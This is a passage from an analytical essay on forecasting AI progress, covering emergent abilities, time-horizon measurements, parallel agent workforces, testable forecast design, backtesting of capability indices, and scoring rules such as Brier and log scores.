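Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent finish jobs ten times as long. This helps explain why the ECI can rise linearly while time horizons grow exponentially. When a system has a nearly perfect score, each fixed gain in log-odds divides its error rate by a fixed factor and multiplies the length of job it can finish by the same factor.

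A forecaster can use the formula to turn a projected score into a chance of success. An agent that is 99% reliable at a step has log-odds of 4.6. The central forecast adds 40 ECI points by November 2028, or about 1.7 units at 24 points a unit. On steps with a slope of 1, that raises reliability to 99.8% and the chance of finishing a 100-step job from 37% to 83%. The 80% range for the score, 185 to 235, puts the chance of finishing the job between 53% and 92%, and Epoch AI's 14-point trend puts it at 73%. If the slope is 0.5 instead, the central forecast gives 65%.

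Real jobs rarely fit the formula exactly, because mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that completely misunderstands one job in a hundred and does the others perfectly is also 99% reliable per step on average, but it finishes 99% of its jobs.

Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it finishes 90% of 100-step jobs without getting better at first attempts. Todd notes that this is why many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially.

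The reliability that long jobs need is also the hardest to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of training compute, then improved abruptly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such a jump by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

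Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a test accepts a five-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 99% it scores 95%. A sharp rise in the score may therefore come from a smooth improvement in per-digit accuracy.

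"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the sudden jump in scores became a steady climb. Larger test sets also showed that small models had been doing better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. The paper also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a harsh enough rule.

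Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring rule gave partial credit, so the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and other colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to each particular wrong option, which is harder to predict than the probability of the right one.

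Some jumps in ability can be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models further on the task being tested, which made the jump appear at a lower level of general ability. They report that this let them anticipate the ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute, which is roughly a year's notice at the recent rate of compute growth.

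People who use AI often care about the harsh metric because a nearly correct answer can be useless, as when a payment has one of its ten digits wrong. Forecasters still do better to project the smooth metric and then convert the result to the harsh one. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-4, when it predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

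### Two views of what a trend can reveal

In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a line that has been straight for years often stays straight for another year or two. They object that nobody knows which values on the line correspond to which real abilities. A forecaster could project perplexity accurately and still have no idea how well the resulting model would play chess until someone ran it. They add that nobody knows where on the graph AI becomes able to kill everyone.

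This objection is strong for abilities that no model has yet shown. It overstates the problem for other abilities, because once several models have attempted a task, a forecaster can measure how success at it varies with the score. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming results this way.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a forecaster can still say that the ECI will probably be between 185 and 235 in late 2028, and can name the scores this implies on existing tests. But the forecaster can't claim that a score of 214 brings a particular new ability, or that the ability won't appear by late 2028.

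Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers trends the more reliable method for forecasting tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that AI can't do, or does very badly, he thinks forecasters should ask how much computation, data and feedback they require. People who extrapolate from current abilities tend to imagine the same kind of AI doing slightly more. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that lists what AI could and couldn't do but has no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

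Erdil finds the same mistake in an influential 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In this estimate, roughly 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed to language models, and about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable to automate. If AI cuts the total cost of these tasks by 15%, productivity on them rises by 17.6%, which adds about 0.8% overall by Erdil's rounded arithmetic. He finds this reasonable for a slightly better language model. But the result is proportional to the share of tasks exposed, and today's share is a poor guide to the share in ten years.

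Erdil's alternative starts from the brain, which shows that about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and about 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years of learning, are enough for any human mental task with the right algorithm. AI developers already have that much computing power, and for most tasks they have enough data, so the algorithm is what's missing. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Erdil puts the field's total use of compute so far somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP and expects it to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three powers of ten. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, then:

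chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = 3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by using more compute to train and run it. The estimate depends heavily on how much compute evolution's search needed. If it had needed only 10³⁶ FLOP, the same formula would give 50%.

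The method is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will gain abilities. Erdil expects AI to match people first at tasks where it has the most data and people benefit least from evolution. By this reasoning, AI would match people at scientific reasoning before perception and physical dexterity, the reverse of what many economists assumed.

Erdil thinks forecasters can give dates for tasks that AI can already partly do, but only a broad probability for tasks it can't yet do at all. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject even the broad probability. But a government that must decide now whether to prepare needs some estimate, and the assumptions behind Erdil's are at least explicit. A score of zero on a task is no reason to predict that success is decades away.

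### How the scores compare with real work

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

These results illustrate the emergence dispute. Anyone who counted only acceptable work would record zero for all six models, and would probably report a breakthrough when one passed. The average marks show that Fable 5.2 is already fairly close to passing.

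They also show how much a general score can miss, because the two models have roughly the same ECI score. The difference between 82% and 65% is 0.9 in log-odds. On a test with a slope of 1, that would be about 22 ECI points, or a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. This conversion is rough because an average mark isn't quite a success rate, but a forecast for Epoch AI's kind of work could easily be off by a year if it used the ECI alone.

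On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that can't recognise better work will have trouble correcting its own, so this is evidence against the hope that error correction will soon make very long jobs feasible. The models did better at analysing a data centre, a task on which two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

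OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. If a project needed one of each and the outcomes were independent, the agents would complete about 20% of such projects. Succeeding at every check would raise that only to 25%. For a job with several parts, a forecaster should therefore project the weakest skill separately, because the average score across skills can rise for years without making the job feasible.

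### Checking Naam's comparison

At 80% success, Naam's conversion from ECI scores gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a much larger gap than Epoch AI's grading suggests. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

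OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use agents, uses an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded. It sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. Naam used a November report that OpenAI published under the same main title. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the later success rates for tasks that agents completed without help.

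These rates allow a rough check, because METR's curve has two unknowns and two success rates are enough to fit it. The table treats two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long.

| Month in 2026 | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
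| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his reading of OpenAI's data looks sound. The fit also agrees with his finding that the 80% horizon grew slowly. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is within the range of METR's published trends. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. The Rundown AI also points out that some of the growth may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

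The gap is also smaller at 50%. Naam's ratio of 33 implies that the conversion gave OpenAI's own model an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours. In METR's original study, horizons at 50% were four to six times longer than at 80%, so the projection at 50% would be 26 to 40 hours. That is 12 to 18 times the implied internal figure of 2.2 hours.

Much of the remaining gap may come from a difference in whose working time is counted. METR bases its horizons on the times of contractors, who can take 5 to 18 times longer than people who know the code. OpenAI doesn't specify whose working time it estimates. If it means its own researchers, this difference alone could account for most of the gap.

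METR (2026) also notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. These differences support Naam's argument, because they are real obstacles that METR's horizons leave out.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are too small to explain a 33-fold gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in those estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, so METR's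 trend is much more certain than the horizon lengths themselves.

Naam also answers objections from critics. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure to convert. This is fair, since METR considers its own measurements reliable only up to 16 hours, and the converted figure is 26.7 hours. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's own model with its own data.

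The last objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the researcher's idea doesn't work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates would imply an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes on the others, which would close only half of the gap.

Naam is right that a projected horizon of 27 hours doesn't justify handing 27-hour jobs to the system. But he goes too far in saying the charts are wrong, because the 50% horizon inside OpenAI seems to be growing at about the rate they show. A forecaster can keep the charts' growth rate, start from a success rate measured in the relevant workplace, and use separate trends for 50% and 80% reliability.

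A success rate of 46% can already be worth having. If an AI attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *c*, and a person doing the job costs *h*, it pays to try the AI first when its chance of success is greater than:

(*a* + *c*) / *h*

If an eight-hour job takes two hours to check and an AI attempt costs as much as one hour of the person's time, the threshold is a 37.5% success rate. OpenAI's agents would have fallen just short in October, with a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Use of AI can therefore rise abruptly when its success rate passes a modest level, if people can check the result reliably.

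### Speed, copies and shared learning

A skill score measures how well a system does a task, but not how quickly the system works, how many copies can run at once, or whether the copies learn from one another. Steinhardt estimated all three for GPT2030, the hypothetical system in his 2023 essay.

Steinhardt measured speed against human thought, which he put at 380 words a minute. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute and the smaller GPT-3.5 about 1,200. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips and software speed them up. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed. A company could make each copy faster by running fewer copies. Cutting total output by a factor of *k* makes each copy *k*² times faster, so a fivefold cut would raise the speed from 5 to 125 times human speed.

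He bases his estimate of the number of copies on the fact that a company that can train a model has enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and running it takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the compute used for training could have run it for about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At the human rate of 500 tokens a minute, that is 1.8 billion minutes, or 3,400 years, of thought.

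Steinhardt then projected this figure forward to 2030:

1. Under the scaling law he used, the ratio of training cost to running cost grows with the square root of training compute. A 33,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by about 180, which gives 620,000 years.
2. GPT-3 was four times larger than it should have been for its training budget. Correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.
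3. Good training text may run out, so he lowered the estimate to 1.8 million years.

At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies of the system would do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. This counts work around the clock, so it equals about 7.9 million working years of 2,000 hours each.

The estimate for learning assumes that the company applies what each copy learns to all of them. A million copies learning for one day gather a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500. He estimated the number of copies in two ways. The training hardware could run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, and a chatbot with twenty times ChatGPT's early-2023 audience would produce about a million person-days of text a day.

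| Quantity | Steinhardt's estimate for 2030 | Range | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 times human | 0.5 to 20 times | better hardware outweighing larger models |
| Work from the training budget | 1.8 million years | 0.4 to 10 million | training compute of about 10²⁸ FLOP and enough data |
| Shared learning | 2,500 years a day | none given | a million copies whose lessons the company can combine |

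The ranges cover the middle half of Steinhardt's probability, so he expected the true speed to fall outside its range half the time. The learning figure is the easiest to misread, because 2,500 years of experience does not mean 2,500 years of growing skill. A million copies that answer similar questions will learn many of the same lessons. Steinhardt expects little loss from this overlap, because developers already train models on millions of examples at a time.

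He also named three limits on such a workforce: its uneven skills, the time and cost of experiments, and how long it could work without help. He guessed that GPT2030 would do the equivalent of several days of human work before needing correction. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours. OpenAI's September report suggests that this last limit still mattered in 2026, since more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

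### Why agent-hours are not research years

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is 440 working years. This doesn't mean that the agents did as much as one person would in 440 years, or as much as 440 people would in one year.

An hour of an agent's time doesn't convert to a fixed number of human hours. At Steinhardt's figure of five times human speed, the total would be 2,200 years of thinking. But the agents may have spent most of it on wordy reasoning or dead ends, and OpenAI's count doesn't measure the quality of the thinking. People with no training in the subject would not have produced the proof in 880,000 hours either.

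The agents also worked in parallel, while a person with 440 years could build each idea on the last. No agent could think for longer than 88 hours, which at five times human speed is equivalent to 11 weeks of full-time work. Copies of one model are also likely to try similar approaches. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding the key idea, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found it. But running more copies wouldn't help if they all shared a blind spot that kept them from finding the idea, because the chance would still be zero.

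More copies help only with work that people can divide up. If a share *a* of a project runs *s* times faster and the rest keeps its old pace:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

Suppose a project would take one person 440 years and 5% of it must be done in sequence. Spreading the other 95% over 10,000 copies working at human speed makes the project only about 20 times faster, so it still takes 22 years. The proof took less than four days, so it can't have needed anything like 22 years of sequential work. Either the search was unusually easy to split among agents, or they found a much shorter route than a person would have taken.

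The same formula applies to research at AI companies, where agent time is growing far faster than output. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 per researcher in October. The Rundown AI reports that in an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If that is their break-even point, six people with agents do as much as ten without, so each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. At October's usage, those six people would use about 34 agent-workdays a day to replace four colleagues, or more than eight agent-workdays for each human workday replaced.

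The survey answers are only guesses, but the formula may explain why the gain is so modest. If agents made 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster, the whole job would go 2.2 times faster. Even if they did that 60% instantly, the job would go only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and names computing power as another limit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that agents were automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

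Comparing results is more informative than comparing hours. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This figure includes the combined effect of skill, speed and parallel agents, because only the finished script matters. The task had a single number to improve and quick feedback, so the gain on a vaguer research question could be much smaller.

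## Writing a forecast that can be tested, and testing it early

Suppose someone predicts that AI will be superhuman at mathematics by 2030. Two mathematicians could agree on everything that happens until then and still disagree about whether the prediction came true. One could point to the Navier–Stokes proof, and the other to the roughly 90% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems on which its model made no progress. They couldn't settle it because the forecaster never specified which problems or which people count.

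### From a claim to a question

Steinhardt gave a better version in a footnote to his 2023 essay. GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego would receive five theorem statements drawn at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that the model would prove more theorems than the median faculty member and be faster than the median on those it proved.

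The random draw stops anyone from picking problems that suit the model or the professors. But the forecast sets no limit on the money spent running the model, and the model may already have had access to the published proofs. The median professor may also work in a different field, so a model could beat that person and still be much worse than the best combinatorialists.

Five theorems are also too few. Suppose a model can prove 80% of such theorems and a professor can prove 60%. If their results are independent, the model has only a 64% chance of proving more of the five than the professor. With 50 theorems, its chance is about 98%.

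| Part of the question | Vague claim | Gradable version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | "mathematics" | 50 theorems drawn at random from papers that a combinatorics journal has accepted but nobody has put online |
| People | "superhuman" | the best of ten specialists who publish in that journal, with a bonus for each proof |
| Time and cost | none | eight hours a theorem for each person, $1,000 a theorem for the AI |
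| Judge | none | proof-checking software, plus two referees who confirm that each formal statement matches the theorem |
| Date | "by 2030" | any system that exists on 31 December 2029 |
| Outcome | none | the AI proves more of the 50 than the best specialist |
| Probability | none | 95% |

The 95% is high because of the 2026 results. The bigger doubt is whether anyone would run the test, since the specialists alone would need 4,000 hours. A forecaster should therefore say in advance what happens if nobody runs it, and the usual choice is to void the question.

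Other people's forecasts often have to be made testable too. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, turns this into three abilities, which are automating AI research, automating most companies' remote scientific work, and automating the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The forecast would be clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously had none of them. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", which left the probability unclear, so Redwood assumed about 50%.

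Questions about time horizons, like ECI forecasts, should name the version of the measure. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had tested on both its original and revised tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon on the original tasks matched about 1.2 doublings on the revised ones, so a forecast of four doublings on the old version would be nearly five on the new one.

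### Judging answers that nobody else could produce

The best way to judge a result in mathematics is with a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a proof compiles only if every step follows from the rules. Lean guarantees only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

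OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its October papers, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups rests on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

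A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The theorem doesn't depend on the written version, so a forecast that AI would prove it still comes true. Testing a forecast that AI would write a correct paper about it also requires a human referee.

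Outside mathematics, researchers can often use an experiment to check an answer that no expert understands. If an AI designs an enzyme, a laboratory can measure whether it works. Counting only the successes can mislead. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The forecast question should fix the number of attempts and require a second laboratory to repeat any success. Experiments can also take years, and a drug that works in a dish may fail in patients.

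Contests such as chess games need no expert judge either, but a program with a winning record can still have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs with simple strategies designed against them. The result of a contest is also weak evidence about any single decision. A player can see that a chess program won without being able to tell whether its 23rd move was a mistake.

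Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for mistakes in single decisions by finding answers that can't all be right. For example, if a chess position has no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. They rotated and reflected 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The rating changed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of cases, and by more than 0.5 in about one case in 1,100. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after its recommended move was played.

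The same approach works for events that haven't happened yet. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the chance of an event and, separately, of its opposite, the two added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 11% of cases. Telling the model to consider both questions together cut this to 3%, but it then gave inconsistent answers more often when they reworded a question. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this side effect is a good reason to keep some consistency checks out of training.

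A system that passes these checks may still be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists several rules that probabilities should obey, including this one for any two events *P* and *Q*:

chance of *P* + chance of *Q* = chance of either + chance of both

A system that answers 50% to every question satisfies this rule and passes the tests for opposites and rewording. Consistency checks can therefore show that a superhuman system has made a mistake, but they can't establish that it is superhuman.

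### A small backtest

We can learn something about a forecasting method before its forecasts come due by backtesting it, which means fitting it to old data only and checking its predictions against what came next. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 models, which they sorted by release date and split into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

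Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general ability from the date, and then scores from general ability, reduced the error to 8.2 points. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each group contained few frontier models. The best of the six methods also tends to perform better in the backtest than it will later, because some of its lead is luck.

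For example, nine reasoning models in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores each set a new record between September 2024 and the end of 2025. A straight line fitted to their scores rises 13.1 points a year. The table below extends that line, with 90% prediction intervals from the standard formula for a new observation.

| Model | Release (2026) | Predicted | 90% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
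| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 153.7 to 158.8 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 157.2 | 154.6 to 159.9 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.0 | 156.2 to 161.8 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 160.7 | 157.8 to 163.6 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 166.2 | 162.7 to 169.6 | 174 |

The first four scores all fall inside their intervals, but this is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough, because intervals that captured only 70% of new scores would still contain all four about a quarter of the time. The errors are more informative. The first prediction was almost exact and the next three were too low, an early sign that the line was too shallow. Fable 5.2 then scored more than four points above its interval.

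The backtest also benefits from hindsight. It uses scores from September 2026, and the index revises old scores as new results come in. More importantly, it starts the line at the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI didn't report the change of pace until April 2026. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had only the five record-setters from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through those rises 2.3 points a year, and all 13 record-setters from September 2024 to June 2026 scored above its 90% interval. Ho and colleagues encountered the same change with a cut-off of October 2024, because every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. A backtest should therefore use several cut-offs, including some just before a known break.

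Epoch AI's own intervals are wider because they also allow for errors in the scores. Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, then adds the usual scatter of models around the line. With data up to June, its 90% interval for the score on Fable 5.2's release date ran from 164.4 to 173.9. The central estimate was still about six points too low, but the actual score was right at the upper edge of the interval.

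### Milestones and conditions

A backtest can't help much when a forecaster expects the future to break with the past. In that case, the forecaster can name events that should happen before the predicted outcome. In late 2025, Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's forecast, working backward from powerful AI in March 2027 and comparing the resulting milestones with its own expectations.

| Date | If powerful AI arrives in March 2027 |
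|---|---|
| March 2026 | engineers work 1.8 times as fast, and AI usually completes one-day tasks |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |

Redwood expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. The two views therefore led to very different predictions well before 2027, which makes the milestones useful. A milestone is a poor test if both sides expect it, or if it can be reached without the consequence people care about. Redwood's example is the share of code that AI writes. In late 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, but the engineers reported being only 20% to 40% faster.

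Redwood also said in advance how it would respond. It gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, and said it would raise this to about 15% if the June milestone came true. A consistency check is possible here. If powerful AI could arrive on time only by way of the June milestone, then:

6% = 15% × chance of the milestone

That makes the milestone 40% likely, which is hard to reconcile with expecting only a 1.75-fold speed-up by the end of the year. Either much of the 6% came from the chance of a sudden breakthrough after June, or the numbers are slightly inconsistent. Redwood called them rough, but readers could notice the problem only because it published them.

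Forecasts can also depend on conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend this because an unconditional probability doesn't tell decision-makers whether their choices would change it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the ECI will pass 200 by November 2028 if training compute at least triples each year, and 40% if it doesn't. With a 60% chance of the faster compute growth, the overall forecast is:

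0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

If compute growth slows, only the 40% forecast is scored and the other is void. This separates errors about how fast compute grows from errors about how compute affects capability.

The condition has to be observable, though, and training compute increasingly isn't. In Costa's sample, 19 of 27 closed models had no public compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Company spending on chips would therefore be a better condition. For research speed, the condition could be a range for METR's next estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic, with a rule for what happens if METR doesn't publish one.

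### Scoring the answer

A scoring rule gives a forecast a numerical score once the question resolves. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Many natural rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, while saying 100% gives 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

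The Brier score fixes this by squaring the distance. Over *N* questions with forecasts *pᵢ* and outcomes *oᵢ* of 1 or 0, it is the average:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

The same forecaster now expects 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so honesty is the better choice.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. Its negative is the same quantity as a language model's loss on a single token.

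| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% adds little to the Brier score if the event doesn't happen, but it doubles the penalty under the log score. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that the log score penalizes overconfidence much more harshly than underconfidence. The log score suits questions about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. The Brier score is safer for comparing people over many ordinary questions, since one bad miss can't outweigh all their other forecasts.

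Forecasts of a value usually come as a range. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for the interval score, which penalises wide ranges and also misses. For a range from *l* to *u* that should contain the answer with probability 1 − *α*:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × distance by which the answer falls outside

A lower score is better. For an 80% range, *α* is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10 to the score. The table compares scores for the central forecast's 80% range for the ECI in November 2028 and a bolder range.

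| 80% range | Score if the ECI is 210 | Score if the ECI is 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 185 to 235 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 to 225 | 25 | 175 |

A single range shows little about where within it the forecaster expects the answer to fall. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a weighted interval score, which combines the scores for several ranges with the error of the central estimate.

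The interval score also works for dates, with years or months in place of points, but nobody can compute it until the event happens. A forecast that AI will reach some level between 2028 and 2040 could go unscored for a long time. A better forecast gives a probability that the event happens by the end of each year from 2027 on, so that each probability can be scored when its year ends.

### Twenty questions can be one test

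Suppose a forecaster names 20 benchmarks and gives each an 80% chance of reaching some score by the end of 2027. If the results were independent and the 80% was right, about 16 of the forecasts would come true and the Brier score would be close to 0.16. But the same models take all 20 tests, so the results aren't independent. In the extreme case, the forecasts all come true or all fail together, and the Brier score is 0.04 with a probability of 80% and 0.64 with a probability of 20%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then score badly one time in five, and a good score could be the result of luck.

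If every pair of *n* questions has the same correlation *ρ*, their average is as informative as this many independent questions:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

At a correlation of 0.8, 20 questions count as 1.23 independent questions, and 100 count as 1.25. A correlation that high is plausible, since Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single common factor explained around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Forecasting errors may be less correlated than the scores, because a forecaster can misjudge the difficulty of one test, but an error about general progress will affect every forecast.

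Backtests have the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts how many models exceed each of three levels of training compute, and its 90% intervals contain all 12 yearly counts from 2020 to 2023. In four of those cases, the interval and the count were both zero. The other eight counts overlap, because a model above the highest level is also above the other two.

Agreement between forecasting methods can mislead in the same way. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat this as a stronger signal than any one of them. It is somewhat stronger. But the people behind these forecasts read one another's work and watch the same benchmarks. If *k* methods each have a typical error of *s* years and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average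 is:

*s* × √[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*]

If four methods each had an error of two years, their average would be off by one year if the errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the average would be off by 1.76 years, barely better than using one method.

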